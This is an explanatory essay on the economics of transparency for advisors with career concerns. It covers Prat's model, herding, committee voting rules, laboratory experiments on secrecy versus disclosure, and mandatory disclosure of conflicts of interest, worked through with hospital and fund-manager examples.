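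In the model from *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999), managers with no private information about their ability herd, while managers with enough of it inefficiently do the opposite, which economists call anti-herding. Career stage may matter too. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Oldtimers*, a 1996 paper by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole that Prat cites, describes managers who exaggerate their own information at first and later become reluctant to respond to new information.

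Anti-herding can also affect other people's advice. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, studies decision makers who want to seem able and can draw on what others know. They contradict public information too often, including other people's recommendations, and some decline to consult advisers even when advice is free. This gives advisers who care only about the outcome a reason to distort their recommendations, because they expect the decision maker to go too far against them. A hospital director who wants to look independent could get distorted advice from doctors whose own careers aren't at stake.

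Competition sometimes leads advisors to contradict the crowd, whatever they know about their own ability. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's work on forecasting contests, a forecaster who says what everybody else says must share the prize if she is right, so she gains by saying something different. Researchers have reported both herding and anti-herding among professional economic forecasters. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a conventional recommendation came from less conventional evidence, and correcting every recommendation in the same direction would sometimes increase the error.

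When advisors know their own ability, the timing of their advice can be informative too. Smirnov and Starkov (2026) model an analyst who knows how competent he is and chooses when to predict a future event. In equilibrium, earlier predictions are more credible and more informative. Every prediction lowers the analyst's reputation in the short run, later ones by more, while silence slowly raises it. An evaluator who can see when a prediction was made learns something he could not learn from its accuracy alone.

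### Advisors who have to study first

In Prat's model, the advisor receives a signal without having to work for it. But a doctor can spend ten minutes or an hour on a scan, and her choice may depend on who will see her recommendation. *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise* (Bar-Isaac, 2012) adds this choice of effort. The agent picks among projects with observable outcomes, and how well the agent knows which project will succeed depends on both ability and effort.

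If the evaluator sees which project the agent chose, the agent leans towards projects that look good, as in Prat's model. Visibility then gives the agent more reason to gather information if the outcomes of those projects depend heavily on how well informed the agent is, and less reason if they depend little on it.

A fund manager may choose investments to impress clients who can see what she buys. If clients admire managers who invest in small technology firms, she may hold too many of them, but she will need careful research to choose the ones that survive. If they instead admire managers who hold a broad market index, research will make almost no difference to her results, and she may stop doing it. In the first case, clients could be better off seeing the portfolio even though their watching distorts it. Condition (4) leaves out this benefit because it takes the quality of the manager's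 information as given.

In an earlier seminar abstract, Bar-Isaac (2009) reports that showing the evaluator the agent's information, and not only the choice of project, can also either strengthen or weaken the incentive to gather information.

### Advisors who want more than a reputation

Prat's agent cares only about what the principal believes. A doctor who also cares about her patients can be honest even where condition (4) fails, especially where it fails only narrowly. How much she has to care depends on how lopsided ability is. The weight she must give to being right, relative to her reputation, was two-thirds in the original example. It falls to 0.37 if good doctors' error rate is 2/5, and to zero if that rate is 1/4 or less.

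How the head uses his belief also matters. Prat assumes that each percentage point of reputation is worth the same to the agent. He justifies this in the 2002 version by supposing that the replacement's quality is unknown in advance and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the agent's chance of staying equal to the principal's belief. The result changes if everyone knows the head will keep any doctor he thinks at least 25 per cent likely to be good. Once good doctors' error rate reaches 1/6, a doctor who recommends the procedure then keeps her job whatever happens, so honesty fails at a lower error rate than under Prat's assumption. If the threshold is 50 per cent, she loses her job when the procedure proves unnecessary, as long as the error rate is below 1/2, and honesty holds up to that rate. In this example, a stricter head can see the doctor's actions over a wider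 range of error rates without undermining honesty. But Prat also shows that, for any payoff that never falls as reputation rises, making the action more visible cannot make honesty easier to sustain.

That result assumes an advisor with no stake in the answer. If a doctor earns money from the procedure, hiding her recommendations may do more to protect her income than to keep her candid. Prat discusses a model by Stephen Morris in which some advisors are biased, and compares a market that sees both the advisor's report and the true state with one that sees neither. Seeing both always improves sorting. It also improves the advice of biased advisors, because they have to hide their bias, but it may worsen the advice of unbiased ones, who may go to extremes to avoid seeming biased. Whether the advice improves overall depends on which effect is larger. Prat leaves open whether hiding only the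 action would work better when advisors may be biased.

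## What if results come late, stay hidden or mislead?

So far, the head of department has known how each patient fared by the time he judges the doctor, but often he would not know. Prat gives the example of a large health-system reform. The public can read its main provisions at once, but its effects take years to develop, so voters have to judge the people behind it largely on what they did.

### How often the evaluator needs to see results

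Suppose good doctors wrongly get signal 1 for one in six patients who do not need the procedure, and everything else in the hospital example stays the same. Under condition (4), doctors can be honest at this error rate if the head sees every recommendation and every result. With 240 doctors, half of them good, the signals are distributed as follows.

| | Signal 1 | Signal 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Good doctor, patient needs the procedure | 60 | 0 |
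| Good doctor, patient does not | 10 | 50 |
| Bad doctor, patient needs the procedure | 30 | 30 |
| Bad doctor, patient does not | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 130 | 110 |

Take a doctor with signal 0, and suppose that the head expects doctors to follow their signals. Of the 110 doctors in her position, 80 have a patient who does not need the procedure, so she thinks the conservative treatment is right with probability 8/11. If she recommends it and is right, the head's belief that she is good will be 50/80, or 5/8. If she is wrong, it will again be 0. When he sees the result, honesty therefore gives her an expected reputation of

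8/11 × 5/8 + 3/11 × 0 = 5/11.

If she recommends the procedure instead, she will probably join the 40 doctors who recommended it unnecessarily, of whom 10 are good. If she is lucky, she will join the 90 who recommended it correctly, of whom 60 are good. She expects

8/11 × 1/4 + 3/11 × 2/3 = 4/11,

so she does better by being honest.

When the head does not see the result, he can judge the doctor only by her recommendation. Of the 110 doctors who recommended the conservative treatment, 50 are good, so if she is honest, he still puts the chance that she is good at 5/11. But 70 of the 130 who recommended the procedure are good, so pretending to have signal 1 now raises his estimate to 7/13.

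Let *r* be the probability that the head sees the result. The doctor will be honest if

5/11 ≥ r × 4/11 + (1 − r) × 7/13.

Rearranging gives

r ≥ (7/13 − 5/11) / (7/13 − 4/11) = (12/143) / (25/143) = 12/25.

The head therefore needs to see at least 48 per cent of the results. The same calculation at other error rates shows that this share rises quickly as ability becomes more lopsided.

| Good doctors' error rate | Share of results the head must see for honesty to last |
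|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/10 | 22% |
| 1/6 | 48% |
| 1/5 | 66% |
| 1/4 | 100% |

At error rates above 1/4, honesty is still possible if he sees only some of the recommendations and the doctor cannot tell in advance which ones. At the original error rate of 1/2, honesty is possible if he sees all of the results and no more than 2/7 of the recommendations, or about 29 per cent. That limit falls to 2/13, or 15 per cent, if he sees only half of the results, and to 8 per cent if he sees a quarter of them.

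Prat's Proposition 4 generalizes this. Advisors can be honest only if the evaluator's chance of seeing the action stays within a limit, and that limit never falls as the chance of seeing the consequence rises. Only the fear of a visible failure deters conformism. An advisor who pretends to have the smart signal will probably turn out to be wrong, but this does her no harm if nobody finds out. Prat considers only full honesty and complete pooling, so the proposition is about discipline and does not settle how much the evaluator learns about ability.

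### Releasing the advice with the result

Prat concludes from this that an evaluator should not learn of an action, or of the intention to take it, before its consequences are visible. Suppose the head renews contracts each December, when he knows 40 per cent of the year's results, and good doctors are wrong one time in six. If he sees each recommendation as it is made, those results are too few to keep the doctors honest. They all recommend the procedure, and half of the patients get the right treatment. If the hospital instead releases each recommendation together with its result, he will have both in 40 per cent of cases and neither in the rest. Pretending then hurts a doctor in the cases he sees and gains her nothing in the others. The doctors can therefore stay honest, in which case about 71 per cent of patients get the right treatment.

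This works only if the delay does not depend on the advice. If the harm from an unnecessary procedure takes longer to appear than the harm from a missed one, the results the head has by December will be a biased sample. Releasing the recommendations and results together is also not enough when ability is very lopsided. At an error rate of 1/2, the hospital would have to withhold the recommendations from the head until he had decided on the contract.

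Prat finds some support for the rule in freedom-of-information law. Citing a 2001 survey by Maurice Frankel, he reports that all of the more than thirty countries with open-government codes allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress. Even in Sweden, which has the oldest and perhaps the most forceful such law, citizens had no right to information about a public decision until the government implemented it. Officials released working papers and internal recommendations only then, when voters could begin to judge the consequences.

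The Swedish practice fits the theory loosely, because a policy's consequences only begin when it is implemented. A health reform might need another five years before anyone could tell whether the advice behind it was good. Until then, voters would be judging the advisers on their recommendations alone, which Prat's rule is supposed to prevent. Governments also have other reasons to keep unfinished business private, such as protecting their negotiating position. The US Federal Reserve comes closer to the rule, because it waits about five years before publishing transcripts of its policy meetings.

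### Pension funds and mutual funds

Prat also suggests that action transparency might explain a puzzle about investment returns. Investors in US mutual funds typically choose a fund by its yearly returns. A company that hires managers for its pension fund also hears them explain their strategy. Pension managers face closer scrutiny from professionals with large stakes, so one might expect them to earn higher returns than mutual fund managers.

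Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry*, found the opposite. They cite industry figures for 1971 to 1980, when 74 per cent of equity pension funds and 42 per cent of equity mutual funds did worse than the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The average pension fund returned 6.9 per cent a year and the average mutual fund 9.2 per cent. From several studies, they estimated that mutual funds had outperformed pension funds by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year before fees.

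They drew this conclusion cautiously. Mutual funds held more shares in small companies, which could account for some of the difference, and had done poorly in the most recent years, from 1983 to 1989. Their explanation also involves both managers who want to look able and the corporate treasurer who hires them and wants to protect his job. He prefers outside managers because he can blame and replace them, and he hires consultants to help choose them, which spreads the responsibility further. He may want a strategy he can defend to his superiors, whatever the managers would have chosen.

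Later evidence makes the comparison much weaker. Research using each pension fund's own benchmark and more complete cost data found that pension funds performed close to their benchmarks, while mutual funds of similar size fell well short of theirs. The researchers attributed the difference to large pension funds' bargaining power and capacity to monitor managers properly. The two kinds of fund differ in costs, clients and size as well as in what investors see, so neither result isolates the effect of watching a manager's strategy.

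### When seeing the result does harm

In Prat's model, an evaluator has no reason to avoid seeing results, partly because the model assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden let the harm depend on the kind of mistake, and find that seeing results can then leave the evaluator worse off.

The 240 doctors show how this can happen. Suppose that withholding a necessary procedure does four times as much harm as performing an unnecessary one. A doctor with signal 0 still thinks that the conservative treatment is probably right, but there is a 3/11 chance that her patient needs the procedure. Her patient would be better off having it, because 3/11 × 4 is more than 8/11 × 1. If the head sees the recommendations but never the results, all the doctors may recommend the procedure, and 120 patients will have it unnecessarily. If he sees the results too,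 doctors can gain by following their signals. They will then recommend 40 unnecessary procedures and withhold 30 necessary ones, which does as much harm as 160 unnecessary procedures. More patients get the right treatment, but the total harm is greater because the doctors are trying to be right as often as possible, not to minimize harm.

Another assumption is that the evaluator cares only about the advisor's ability. *The Perverse Incentive of Knowing the Truth* (Garcia-Martinez, 2013) adds the possibility of bias. In its model, some experts are perfectly informed and always honest, and some are biased and always take the same action. The rest are ordinary experts with imperfect signals, who want to look like the honest experts and not the biased ones. The paper's example of a biased expert is someone who opposes financial regulation whatever the evidence. In a hospital, it might be a doctor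 who recommends the procedure to everyone because the device maker pays her.

Suppose that 20 per cent of doctors are perfectly informed, 5 per cent are biased towards the procedure, and the other 75 per cent are ordinary doctors, who get a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time. When an ordinary doctor's signal favours the procedure, what she recommends depends on how often the head sees the result. If he sees her recommendation but almost never the result, in the model she goes against her signal about half of the time to avoid looking biased. If he always sees the result, she always goes against it. A doctor who recommends the procedure and turns out to be wrong cannot be perfectly informed and may well be biased. The ordinary doctor has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, so she avoids that risk by advising against the procedure. Overall, her advice is right about 55 per cent of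 the time when results are almost never visible, and 50 per cent of the time when they always are.

This happens only when biased experts are neither too rare nor too common and ordinary experts' signals are fairly weak. The head must also see the recommendation. If he saw only whether the doctor was right, she could not distance herself from the biased doctors by recommending something else. Seeing results would then encourage honesty, as it does in Prat's model.

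### When the advisor can avoid having a result

In Prat's model, every recommendation leads to a success or a failure. In practice, a doctor who advises against the procedure may never be proved wrong. In the model from Lukyanov and Vlasova's *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, only the risky option produces an informative result, and an expert who recommends the safe one keeps the reputation she already had. She recommends the risky option only if her confidence that it will succeed is at least

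F / (S + b + F),

where *F* is what a failure would cost her in reputation, *S* is what a success would gain her and *b* is any bonus for success. If a failure would cost her 0.3 and a success would gain her 0.2, she needs to be 60 per cent confident. A bonus worth 0.1 lowers this to 50 per cent.

In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) show why an expert with the same interests as her organisation would be too cautious without such a bonus. In their numerical illustration, an expert's confidence in a risky project is equally likely to be anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent, and the organisation would like her to recommend every project that is at least 50 per cent likely to succeed. If she did, the average recommended project would have a 62.5 per cent chance of success. Because evaluators would expect many successes, they would raise their estimate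 of the probability that she is able from 0.50 to only 0.56 after a success, but lower it to 0.40 after a failure. If her project had exactly a 50 per cent chance, she would expect their estimate to average 0.48, so she is better off recommending the safe option and staying at 0.50. Even with some stake in the project, she recommends it only if she is at least about 52.5 per cent confident that it will succeed.

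An organisation could correct this by paying for either success or failure, but paying for failure would be cheaper. The payment has to change the mind of an expert who is about as likely to fail as to succeed, so paying her after either outcome encourages her by about the same amount. But of every 100 risky recommendations, about 63 succeed and 37 fail. Most of the successes come from confident experts who would have made the recommendation anyway, and a bonus for success would go to all of them. In the illustration, payment for failure costs about 39 per cent less. A promise not to dismiss anyone over a recommendation that was reasonable at the time would have the same effect as a cash payment.

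An expert who is paid when her project fails might recommend bad projects. Lukyanov and colleagues partly avoid this problem by assuming that she values success enough never to prefer a project because it is likely to fail. They also leave out effort, though payment for failure may make her study the project less carefully. Even in their model, removing all of the excess caution is never worthwhile, because the last projects she could be persuaded to recommend would barely break even, while the organisation would have to pay for every failure. These remedies also depend on contracts that tie pay to the recommendation and its result, which Prat assumes are unavailable.

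Organisations often add a committee to approve risky advice. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, this doesn't change the advice. If the committee lets through only half of the risky recommendations, the expert's chance of gaining from a success and her chance of losing from a failure both halve, so she needs the same confidence as before to recommend a risk. The committee only leaves fewer results from which to learn about her.

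A committee that can recognise bad projects has a different effect, which depends on who hears about its decisions. If outsiders learn that it rejected a project, they think as badly of the expert as if the project had failed. If the rejection stays confidential, they can't tell a rejected project from safe advice, so she has less to fear from making a risky recommendation. This helps only while she is too cautious. In the illustration, the organisation can pay her enough to make her as bold as it wants, but a confidential committee that catches just 5 per cent of bad projects could replace that payment entirely. One that caught more would make her too bold unless the organisation restrained her. Liu and Sanyal (2011), in *When Second Opinions Hurt*, similarly find that less well-informed experts recommend a reform more often when a principal can cancel it after bad early news and so never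 learns whether it would have worked.

### When a good record misleads

An expert who avoids doubtful cases also makes her record harder to interpret. Suppose an expert in the same illustration becomes more cautious and recommends only projects with at least a 70 per cent chance of success. She now recommends a tenth of projects instead of half, and her success rate rises from 62.5 to 72.5 per cent, although she is no better at judging projects.

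Lukyanov and Vlasova predict this pattern among experts with strong reputations, provided that a better reputation increases the damage from a failure more than the benefit of a success. In *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (2025), they give one reason why the damage might increase more. People carry out advice more diligently when they trust the advisor. If a patient follows every instruction from a famous surgeon and the operation still fails, it is hard to blame the patient. The surgeon therefore has more to lose from a failure than a colleague whose patients are less careful.

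Publishing results can have this effect on surgeons whether or not they are famous. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy and have a 1 per cent risk of dying if she operates. The other 20 are very ill, with a 10 per cent risk if she operates and 30 per cent if she does not. If she operates on all of them, her published death rate will be 2.8 per cent. She can bring it down to 1 per cent by refusing the 20 very ill patients, but about six of them will then die instead of two. The hospital can adjust the published rate for how ill each patient was, but the surgeon will usually know things about her patients that the adjustment leaves out, so she can still turn away those who are sicker than their records suggest.

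Advisors can also protect their records by giving vaguer advice. In *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies 2022), an expert can recommend an action outright or only under a certain condition. A doctor might recommend a procedure to everyone with a disease, or only to those with a particular blood marker. Suppose the blanket advice is right half of the time whoever gives it, while the conditional advice is right 90 per cent of the time if the doctor is competent and 50 per cent of the time if she is not. If a quarter of doctors are competent, the conditional advice is right 60 per cent of the time on average. But giving it can damage the doctor's reputation. Patients start with a 25 per cent belief that she is competent, which rises to 37.5 per cent if the conditional advice is right and falls to about 6 per cent if it is wrong. Blanket advice leaves it at 25 per cent either way. Patients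 do not know which conditions she could have mentioned, so they cannot hold the omission against her.

Whether she gives the better advice depends on how she values her reputation. If every percentage point of reputation is worth the same to her, as Prat assumes, she gives the conditional advice, because the possible gain and loss balance out and she also cares about being right. If losing reputation hurts her more than gaining it helps, she may prefer the blanket advice. Suppose the hospital will keep her only if it thinks she is at least 25 per cent likely to be competent. Blanket advice keeps her job safe, while conditional advice gives her a 40 per cent chance of losing it. Davies points out that the hospital could fix this by raising or lowering the threshold. At 5 per cent she would keep her job whatever happened, and at 40 per cent she would lose it whatever happened. Either way, her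 advice could no longer affect her job, so she might as well give the best advice she can.

A bad result may also lead someone to examine how the advisor reached her decision. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2023), in *The wrong kind of information*, study agents whom a court may punish after a failure, although it can check only some of what they knew. For example, a court can check a doctor's test results but not what she noticed when she examined the patient. Even if she means well, she will rely too much on the tests and too little on her own examination, because she could defend a mistake if the tests had supported her decision.

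## What changes when several advisors are watched?

Hospitals often refer difficult cases to a panel of doctors, and the head of department can compare the panel's members. If two doctors look at the same scans and disagree, he knows, even before he learns how the patient fares, that at least one of them is wrong. But the members can also use their joint decision to conceal who contributed what. The hospital might show him only the decision, the decision and the members' votes, or everything they said to one another.

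### Why committees hide disagreement

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) models a committee that decides whether to adopt a project whose true value outsiders never learn. The members care about the project and about seeming able. Able members always judge it correctly and the others guess, but no member knows which type she is. They present their views simultaneously, so nobody can copy, and then vote.

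Suppose 80 hospitals each ask two doctors whether to adopt a new procedure. Half of all doctors are able, and the procedure has an even chance of working, but it does more harm when it fails than good when it works. On average, both doctors will favour it in 25 pairs, both will oppose it in 25, and they will disagree in 30. Able doctors never disagree with each other, so a doctor has a 60 per cent chance of being able if the pair agrees, compared with 33 per cent if they disagree.

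Conflicting views cancel out, so a hospital should adopt the procedure only if both doctors favour it. If outsiders expect this, they will take adoption as proof that the doctors agreed, and will estimate a 60 per cent chance that each doctor is able. Rejection could mean that the doctors disagreed, so it lowers the estimate to 45 per cent. Two doctors who disagree can therefore improve their reputations by adopting a procedure they expect to do more harm than good. If both care enough about reputation, they will sometimes adopt it. They cannot do so every time, because outsiders would then take adoption as the sign of disagreement.

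This temptation depends on how much agreement each decision requires. In a committee with an odd number of members, a simple majority of favourable views may be enough to justify the project. Observers then learn equally little about how far the members agreed whether the committee adopts or rejects the project, and Visser and Swank find that reputation does not distort the decision in this case.

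The doctors also have a reason to mislead outsiders about the meeting. Admitting that they disagreed would lower both their reputations to 33 per cent, so both will claim to have agreed all along. Outsiders who expect this will ignore the claims and judge the doctors by the decision alone.

If outsiders could listen to the meeting, the doctors would do better to be honest. If a doctor favours the procedure, there is a 62.5 per cent chance that her colleague does too. She therefore expects a reputation of 50 per cent if she says what she thinks and 43 per cent if she says the opposite. Once a disagreement is public, adopting the procedure cannot restore the doctors' reputations, so they might as well do what is best for patients. This works only if the doctors cannot meet informally beforehand and agree on what to say.

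Members may also mislead each other if some care more about reputation than others. Those who most want to seem able will exaggerate the project's benefits when nobody can check their claims. Requiring a unanimous vote gives the final say to the member who cares least about reputation, but it can waste information. Suppose two members of a five-person committee care little about reputation and the other three care a great deal. Under unanimity, those three exaggerate so much that the others ignore them, and the decision rests on two honest opinions. If three votes are enough to adopt the project, those three can be honest with one another, so the decision rests on three opinions, although it leans towards adoption.

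Visser and Swank connect this to the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The CIA officials who developed the plan were its most active advocates, while other advisers kept serious doubts to themselves. The model fits this account, but so does ordinary deference to senior officials.

Renes and Visser (2018) tested a version of the model in the laboratory and found only limited evidence that members consciously formed united fronts. When members could not make statements to influence the people assessing them, decisions got worse and the assessments became less accurate overall. This suggests that members' statements about their committee's work can be more informative than the theory predicts.

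### Voting without discussion

Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, studied committee members who know how able they are and vote without consulting one another. When votes are secret, outsiders can judge each member only by the joint decision. Members then vote more often for the side that the voting rule favours, for example against a reform that needs a supermajority.

A voting rule can have this effect. Suppose a hospital adopts a reform only if all three doctors on a panel vote for it. Two in five doctors are able and always right, and the others guess. Outsiders see only the decision and, later, whether it was right. They assume that each doctor votes for what she believes, and they form the following beliefs about each member.

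| | Decision was right | Decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel adopts the reform | 57% likely to be able | 0% |
| Panel blocks the reform | 41% | 31% |

If the panel adopts a bad reform, all three doctors must have voted for it, so none of them is able. If it blocks a good one, a single doctor may have been responsible, and the other two may still be able. A doctor whose vote decides the matter therefore protects her reputation best by blocking the reform unless she is at least 61 per cent sure that it will work. If two votes out of three were enough to adopt a reform, adopting and blocking would reveal equally much about the doctors' ability, and she would need to be only 50 per cent sure.

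Publishing the votes removes this effect, because outsiders can judge each doctor by her own vote. But able members then vote too often against whatever seemed more likely beforehand. Like some single advisors, they do this to distinguish themselves from weaker ones. Levy finds that committees whose votes are public accept reforms more often, and that a secret vote can still lead to better decisions with the right voting rule.

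*Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) adds private interests and lets members abstain. In the model, competent members know the right answer and the others know nothing about it. Every member also gains if a particular option wins, whether or not it is right. A public vote discourages competent members from voting for their own interests, because the evaluator will see that they voted for the wrong option.

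Members who know nothing should often abstain. Suppose one doctor on a panel of three knows the answer and votes for it. If the other two abstain, the panel is always right. If they guess, they outvote her whenever both guess wrong, so the panel is right only three times in four. But abstaining in public looks like an admission of ignorance, so uninformed members have a reason to vote anyway. Mattozzi and Nakaguma conclude that public voting is better when private interests are strong, and secret voting when they are weak.

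A secret ballot can also reveal too much if the hospital publishes how many votes each side received. Uninformed members then have less and less reason to abstain as the committee grows. If the hospital publishes only the decision, their reputations depend on whether the committee is right, so they have more reason to leave the choice to informed members.

The accompanying experiment mostly supports the model. More of the informed participants voted correctly under public voting when private interests were strong, and more of the uninformed participants abstained under secret voting when those interests were weak. However, a considerable share of informed participants voted correctly even when they had a strong incentive not to, and some uninformed participants voted against their own interests when they could have abstained. The experimenters set the reputational rewards, paying more for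 a correct vote under public voting, so the results show how voters respond to such rewards but not whether real evaluators would give them.

### When one advisor hears the other first

A patient who wants a second opinion may tell the second doctor what the first one said. *Secret Sequential Advice* (Bag and Sharma, 2016) models two experts who speak in turn and know their own ability. The decision maker hears both recommendations, but the experts care about what the public thinks of them. The public eventually learns whether the decision was right. Under transparency, it also learns what each expert recommended and who spoke first.

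Suppose that half of all doctors are able and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the weak half are right 60 per cent of the time. Two treatments are about equally likely to be better, and the first doctor recommends the one her signal suggests. If a weak second doctor's signal points the other way, she should defer to the first doctor, who is right with probability 2/3. An able second doctor in the same position should disagree, because she is right with probability 3/4. If second doctors do this, a patient who always follows the second opinion gets the right treatment 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if he hears only the first doctor.

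This pattern can last when the public sees only the final decision. Both doctors' reputations improve if the decision is right, so a weak second doctor wants to defer. If the public sees who said what, any second doctor who disagrees will look able, even if she turns out to be wrong, because under this pattern weak doctors never disagree. Weak doctors will then start to disagree too, and the patient can no longer rely on a dissenting second opinion.

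Bag and Sharma prove that, in their model, secrecy never leads to worse decisions than transparency and sometimes leads to better ones. If experts are accurate enough on average, the second expert simply repeats the first under transparency and so contributes nothing. The advantage of secrecy grows when experts can also state how reliable their information is, or when each can speak twice. In both cases, secrecy sometimes lets the decision maker learn everything the experts know.

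### Talking, voting and lying in the laboratory

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) combines private knowledge of ability with open discussion. Its committee has two members and can change the status quo only if both vote to do so. Well-informed members know the right answer for certain, and the others have a weak signal. The members simultaneously announce which option their signal favours, then discuss how well informed they are, and finally vote. Each wants only to persuade an observer that she is well informed, and the observer learns the right answer at the end.

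If the observer sees only the joint decision, he has to give both members the same rating, so they have no reason to deceive each other, and a poorly informed member will follow a well-informed one. If he also sees the discussion and the votes, nobody will admit to being poorly informed. Poorly informed members will also refuse to change their minds, because a well-informed member would never need to. Each member votes according to her original signal, so the two rarely agree on a change.

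In the third regime, which Fehrler and Hughes call mild transparency, the observer sees the votes but not the discussion. They predicted the same decisions as under secrecy, because members could still share everything privately before voting.

An experiment tested the model on 132 students in Zurich, 45 under secrecy, 45 under mild transparency and 42 under full transparency. Each session had 20 rounds. In each, the students formed groups of two voters and an observer, and the computer chose a blue or a red jar at random. The blue jar held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, and the red jar the reverse. A voter had a one-in-four chance of being well informed, in which case her ball always matched the jar's colour. Otherwise her ball was drawn from the jar and matched its colour 55 per cent of the time.

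The voters sent each other a message about their colour, chatted for up to 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red only if both voted for it. The observer then rated how likely each voter was to be well informed. Under secrecy, the observer instead gave one rating for a voter picked at random. Higher ratings earned the voters more money, and the observer was paid mainly for accuracy. The figures below are the rates at which groups made the wrong decision, with the predicted rates in brackets.

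| | Blue jar | Red jar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 28% (25%) | 26% (25%) | 27% (25%) |
| Mild transparency | 16% (25%) | 46% (25%) | 31% (25%) |
| Full transparency | 16% (11%) | 51% (56%) | 33% (34%) |

Groups therefore decided correctly 73 per cent of the time under secrecy and 67 per cent under full transparency. Compared with secrecy, full transparency nearly doubled the errors when the jar was red and reduced them when it was blue, and both differences were statistically significant. But the margins of error are wide enough that the overall difference of six percentage points could be due to chance, and Fehrler and Hughes do not report a test of it.

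The voters' messages differed much more between the regimes.

| | Secrecy | Mild transparency | Full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who said how well informed they were | 92% | 89% | 50% |
| Claims to be well informed that were false | 1% | 8% | 51% |
| Poorly informed voters who lied about their colour | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Well-informed voters who lied about their colour | 0% | 19% | 1% |

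Under full transparency, half of the claims to be well informed were false. Voters were still more honest than the theory predicts. Only a quarter of them were well informed, so three-quarters of the claims would have been false if the claims had contained no information. Observers rated voters about 15 percentage points higher if they claimed to be well informed than if they said nothing, so voters had a reason to lie.

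Poorly informed voters also changed their minds more often than predicted. When a partner reported the other colour and claimed to be well informed, 47 per cent of them gave way under full transparency, compared with a predicted zero, and all of them did under secrecy. Giving way under full transparency cost a voter only 0.65 Swiss francs on average, so the students could afford to help the group. An expert whose career was at stake might be less willing to give way.

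The biggest departure from the theory came under mild transparency, where the votes were published but the discussion stayed private: nearly a fifth of well-informed voters lied to their partners about the colour of their ball. The observers judged each voter by her own vote, whatever the group decided, so a well-informed voter lost nothing by misleading her partner and would stand out more if the partner voted wrongly. Publishing the votes had made the two voters rivals, so they were not always honest even in private.

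The observers were generous, giving average ratings of 36 to 42 per cent when only 25 per cent of voters were well informed. They distinguished the two kinds of voter best under full transparency, rating well-informed voters 61 per cent on average and the others 29 per cent, compared with 54 and 37 per cent under secrecy. Full transparency therefore improved sorting, even though it led to more mistakes on red jars. In Prat's model, by contrast, action transparency worsens sorting whenever it worsens discipline.

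### Why the results disagree

The effect of transparency depends largely on whether advisors know how able they are. In Visser and Swank's model they don't, so a doctor who changes her mind after hearing a colleague reveals nothing new about her ability. Fehrler and Hughes note that transparency then does at least as well as secrecy. When advisors do know, changing their minds in public is an admission of weakness. Private discussion also becomes more valuable, because it lets weaker advisors find out whom to follow. Real doctors are somewhere in between, since they have some idea of their own ability, particularly outside their specialty, but can be wrong about it.

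A doctor who has heard a colleague speak first can echo or contradict them to make an impression. If the doctors instead submit written opinions before the meeting, they cannot do this, but a weak doctor also cannot defer to an able one, so the panel still needs to talk before it decides.

When a change needs everyone's vote, whether secrecy or transparency favours the status quo can depend on whether members talk. Secrecy favours it in Levy's model, where members cannot talk, but transparency favours it in Fehrler and Hughes's model, where they can. Members who can talk in private often persuade each other to vote for a change, but when the observer is listening they stick to their first opinions, and one dissenting vote is enough to block the change. An organisation that fears a bad change much more than a missed improvement might therefore prefer transparency, even though it causes more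 mistakes overall. The experiment gave observers three points for a correct decision on a blue jar and one for a correct decision on a red jar. Observers earned slightly more from the groups' decisions under full transparency than under secrecy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The models also differ in what outsiders can find out. In Visser and Swank, outsiders never learn whether the project worked, so agreement is their best evidence of ability and members try to appear united. In the other models, outsiders learn the right answer, and a member can gain by being right when colleagues are wrong. If a hospital publishes how each doctor on a panel voted beside the patient's outcome, each doctor has a reason to be right, but may also have a reason to keep what she knows from the rest of the panel.

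## Does revealing an advisor's conflicts of interest help?

A doctor who owns shares in a device maker has a financial reason to recommend a procedure that uses the company's device. Hospitals and regulators often require her to tell the patient about the shares. The disclosure adds information about her motives, rather than about her actions or their results. The patient learns why her advice might be slanted and in which direction, so that he can allow for it. But he may not know how much to discount the advice, and she may change it because he knows about the shares.

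### Knowing too much to listen

Suppose a patient's ideal dose of a drug is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 mg, and only his doctor knows what it is. She wants him to take 30 mg more than that because she has a stake in the drug's sales. He cannot check what she says, and neither of them considers her reputation.

If she names a dose, she will add 30 mg, he will subtract it, and she will add more. Suppose she says only "low" or "high". At first he takes "low" to mean less than 50 mg and "high" to mean more, so he takes 25 mg or 75 mg. If he needs 21 mg, she wants him to take 51 mg, which is closer to 75 than to 25, so she says "high". She does the same whenever he needs more than 20 mg. Once he realises this, he takes 60 mg when she says "high" and 10 mg when she says "low", and she starts saying "high" whenever he needs more than 5 mg. After one more round she says "high" whatever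 he needs, so he ignores her and takes 50 mg.

Suppose half of doctors would instead like patients to take 30 mg less than the ideal dose, because the hospital rewards them for saving money, and patients do not know which kind of doctor they have. The doctors who want lower doses say "high" only to patients who need more than 80 mg, while the others say it to anyone who needs more than 20 mg. Patients who hear "high" need 66 mg on average, and those who hear "low" need 34 mg. If patients take those doses, neither kind of doctor wants to change what she says. The average squared error in the dose is about 31 per cent smaller than if every patient took 50 mg. Telling patients which kind of doctor they have would eliminate this improvement.

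Li, in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, found that when a perfectly informed expert could be biased in either direction, disclosing the bias never benefits the expert or the decision maker. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that both do better without mandatory disclosure in many other cases. Hiding the bias lets the more biased experts communicate more precisely, and may do the same for the less biased ones if the two groups are biased in different directions.

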